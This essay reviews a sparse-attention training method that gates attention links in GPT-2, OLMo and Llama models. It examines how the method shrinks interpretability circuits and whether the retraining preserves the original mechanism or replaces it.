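Softmax divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, so an attention weight is never exactly zero. Penalising the sum of the weights would not make them sparser, because they always add up to 1. Removing small weights afterwards is unreliable. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) points out that a model that needs only one token may still give other tokens more attention, so a threshold can remove the link the model needs while keeping others.

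Keeping the $k$ strongest links at each position gives exact zeros, but it forces every head to attend to the same number of tokens everywhere, even though a head may need many links in one sentence and none in another.

Draye and colleagues therefore use a gate from SPARTAN, a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene affect one another. For each head, the gate from position $i$ to position $j$ is 1 (open) or 0 (closed), and the model draws it at random with

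$$P(G_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i^\top k_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the head's query and key. The head then adds up the values as usual, except that each attention weight is multiplied by its gate:

$$\sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Since the gates use the existing queries and keys, the method can start from the original model's weights. Like Edge Pruning, it trains with a smooth approximation of the random choice, but its gates depend on the text and the model's weights change too.

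Training minimises the expected number of open gates as long as the model's loss on ordinary text stays at or below a target $\tau$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\ \sum_{j \le i} \sigma(q_i^\top k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. In practice, the method minimizes the number of open gates plus $\lambda\,(\text{loss} - \tau)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. $\lambda$ rises when the loss is above the target $\tau$, which puts more emphasis on prediction, and falls when the loss is below it, which puts more emphasis on closing gates. In one run the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and this rule reduced the emphasis on closing gates until the model recovered.

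The target loss was 3.5 for GPT-2 small, on sequences of 64 tokens, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, a larger open model, on sequences of 512. The first version of the paper gave 3.2 for GPT-2 and described this as the original model's loss. If that is the right baseline, a model at 3.5 typically assigns the correct next token about a quarter less probability than the original does, a noticeable decline. OLMo's sparse version stayed close to the original on several standard benchmarks.

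### How many links remain

On average, 0.22% of links stayed open in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. A sequence of 64 tokens has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 links per head, counting each token's link to itself, so an average GPT-2 head keeps about 4.6 of them. A head that attended to one token from each position would have 64 links, or 3.1%, so the average head moves no information at most positions.

The percentages are hard to compare between models because the number of possible links grows with the square of the sequence length. The table includes a preliminary experiment by Draye and colleagues with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and much longer texts.

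| Model | Tokens | Links open | Open links per head | Per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.22% | 4.6 | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 578 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | About 0.4% | About 134,000 | 16 |

OLMo's percentage is twice GPT-2's, but each of its heads has about 16 times as many links per position. Although the Llama model keeps only a small percentage of its attention links, tracing a single head still means following about 16 links from a typical token. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, the sparse Llama model scored 0.919 and 0.922, and a dense version trained on the same data scored 0.918 and 0.925.

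### Smaller circuits

On a task that requires copying repeated text, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to reproduce 90% of its behaviour, while the sparse version needed 9. Those 9 heads also had cleaner patterns, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

Draye and colleagues then compared circuits for IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2, and for a longer version of IOI and Python documentation in OLMo. They ranked heads by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. They did the same for edges between heads. Depending on the task and model, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

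The drop in edges is larger than having fewer heads would produce on its own. A circuit with 4.5 times fewer heads has roughly 20 times fewer pairs of heads, so a 97-fold reduction in edges means the heads are also less connected to one another. Part of this is almost automatic, because a head with no open links on a prompt writes nothing, so all its outgoing edges carry zero.

These counts are lower than they would be for one circuit covering a whole task, because the researchers ranked components separately for each prompt. They also replaced the removed components with either zeros or averages, whichever gave each model the smaller circuit, so the two models' counts may come from different replacement methods. With a single ranking for all prompts, the sparse models still had smaller circuits.

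Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, in which one edge between two features can pass through many heads and tokens. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2, then blocked one head or one token-to-token link (a query-key pair) at a time and measured how much of an edge's value disappeared. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer links and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge's value. Closed links contribute exactly zero, so skipping them cut the calculation time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

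For example, in the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" raise the score of "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of this effect from "large" to the last token, compared with more than forty in the original model. Features for "large" and "opposite" shape the keys of these heads, which explains why the last token attends to "large".

### What a closed link still allows

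A closed gate stops a head from moving a token's value, but the token's key still affects the head's output. This is because the gate acts after softmax, so closed links still take a share of the attention. Suppose a GPT-2 head has one link with $q^\top k = 8$ and 20 links with $q^\top k = -8$. The first gate is almost certainly open and the rest are almost certainly closed. Softmax uses these products divided by 8, so the open link gets a weight of 0.27. If the other products fall to −16, their gates stay closed but the open link's weight rises to 0.50. The head then writes nearly twice as much, although only the keys of tokens behind closed gates have changed.

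Information can also travel between two tokens that have no direct link, because heads in successive layers can pass it on through a third token (value composition). SPARTAN takes this into account by penalising paths instead of links. With $G^l$ for the matrix of gates in layer $l$, and one head per layer, it computes

$$\bar{G} = (G^L + I)\cdots(G^2 + I)(G^1 + I)$$

The entry $\bar{G}_{ij}$ is the number of paths from $j$ to $i$. The identity matrix $I$ is there because each token also keeps its own residual stream.

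The language-model version penalises only links, which could encourage indirect routes between tokens. If information from ten tokens has to reach ten later ones, direct attention takes 100 links. Sending it all through one token in between takes 20 links but still creates 100 paths. I don't know of evidence that the sparse models do this, but a sparse attention pattern might not reveal it.

We also can't tell exactly what a token's stream contains from its position. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues found only a weak relationship between input words and the internal vectors at the same positions in three text classification tasks, whether or not attention was sparse. A link to the position of "Mary" may therefore carry information about something other than that word.

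### Sparse attention for speed

Many current language models use sparse attention for a different reason, which is to process long texts more cheaply. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model with a small "indexer" that scores all earlier tokens before the main attention runs. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives its score for token $s$ when the model is at token $t$ as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}^\top k_s)$$

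where $j$ runs over a few small heads. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. As *IndexCache* (2026) explains, the cost of the main attention therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square, although the indexer still has to compare every pair of tokens. According to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), the GLM-5 models use the same mechanism.

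When each token can attend to only 2,048 selected tokens, the last token of a 131,072-token text keeps 1.6% of its possible links. But a prompt with fewer than 2,048 tokens keeps all of its links, so on the short prompts used in circuit research, such a model is as dense as any other. Ordinary softmax also gives every selected token a weight above zero.

By contrast, Draye and colleagues' method simplifies attention on short prompts but doesn't make the model faster, because it has to compare every query with every key to determine which gates are open. Their optimised code is slightly slower than the standard code for dense attention.

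### Did the training reveal the mechanism or replace it?

The model had a great deal of training in which to adapt to losing links. GPT-2's run lasted seven days on one H100 processor, and its settings imply at least 20 billion tokens, about seven times as many as Yan and colleagues used to train a model of the same shape from scratch. To show that much of the computation in attention is redundant, one would have to be able to delete the links from the original model without this training. The first version of Draye and colleagues' paper nevertheless took the results to suggest such redundancy, and Barez and colleagues similarly say in their survey that many attention patterns "may be redundant noise".

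Dense models have some redundant attention links. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) limited three Llama models to the strongest links at each position without retraining them, and 10 to 15 links were enough on a few knowledge tasks. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) kept one-sixteenth of the links in a Qwen model reading about 500,000 tokens, and average accuracy on retrieval tasks stayed close to normal. Keeping half as many links hurt performance on tasks in which the model had to pick out one of several similar items.

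Some of the removed links probably carried little information. A head with no information to move still has to attend somewhere, often to the first token. The original GPT-2 attends heavily to the first token in its later layers, while the sparse version hardly does so from layer 5 on. *Gated Sparse Attention* reports that another kind of gate similarly reduced attention to the first token, from 47% to under 5%.

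However, this redundancy is much too small to explain the final sparsity. When Draye and colleagues kept only the strongest links in the original models, without further training, the loss rose substantially, yet the sparse GPT-2 averages far fewer than one link per position. *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026) also suggests that the weights need to adapt. Its gates control which tokens' keys and values the model stores, rather than which links it keeps. With the language model frozen, more than 80% of the gates stayed open, compared with only 15.8% in a model of the same size trained with the gates from the beginning.

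The revised paper compares the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2. On IOI and Greater-Than, the two versions shared 40 to 50% of their most important heads. The researchers also compared each sparse head's open links with an equal number of the strongest links in the corresponding dense head. These overlapped by 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that the training reorganises the computation rather than just removing unimportant links, and say they never aimed to preserve the original circuit.

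I think this conclusion is right, but the overlap figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The strongest links in a dense head often lead to the first token, so the useful links could overlap by much more than 5 to 10%. Chen and colleagues also showed that different searches can find very different circuits in a single unchanged model. The figure for heads means little unless we know how much two random selections of heads would overlap.

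Studies of ordinary fine-tuning give mixed evidence on whether it preserves a model's circuits. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) found that GPT-2 small kept 98% of its 300 most important edges after training to reduce a bias, while one circuit in Llama-3 kept none. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) found that only 8 to 29% of the neurons in circuits for three tasks were the same before and after a model was trained to follow instructions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists studies in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, and others in which it bypassed an ability the model still had.

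### Tests that could tell them apart

"Revealed" and "replaced" are not the only possibilities. If ten heads each copy a tenth of a signal and training leaves one head that copies all of it, the circuit is new but the algorithm is the same. A different algorithm would use different information or combine it differently. Several experiments could help distinguish these cases:

- **Frozen weights.** One could keep the original weights and train only a separate set of gates. If the loss stayed low with very few links, those links would have been enough all along. The results above suggest that it wouldn't.
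- **The same fine-tuning without the penalty.** This would show how much the circuits change through further training alone.
- **Patching between models.** One could insert a head's output from the sparse model into the original on the same prompt, and the reverse. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) used such swaps to study fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small. If the outputs are interchangeable, the heads probably still do the same job. If they aren't, the models may merely represent the same information in different directions.
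- **Separating the signals.** One could reverse the name and position signals in IOI separately, as Wang and colleagues did in the original GPT-2, to see whether the sparse model also relies more on position.

The last test seems the most informative to me, because it can detect a change of algorithm even when the heads have changed places. Comparing the models' mistakes on unusual prompts would also be useful, since two algorithms with the same average loss may fail differently.

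No independent replication of the post-training results seems to have appeared yet. Draye and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with the penalty from the start would develop different circuits, though they did train tiny models this way to add two-digit numbers. The model without the penalty spread information over nearly all tokens, while the one with it attended first to the two digits it had to add and then to the carry, if there was one. Both gave correct answers, so the simpler attention pattern was available to both, but only the model trained with the penalty learned it.
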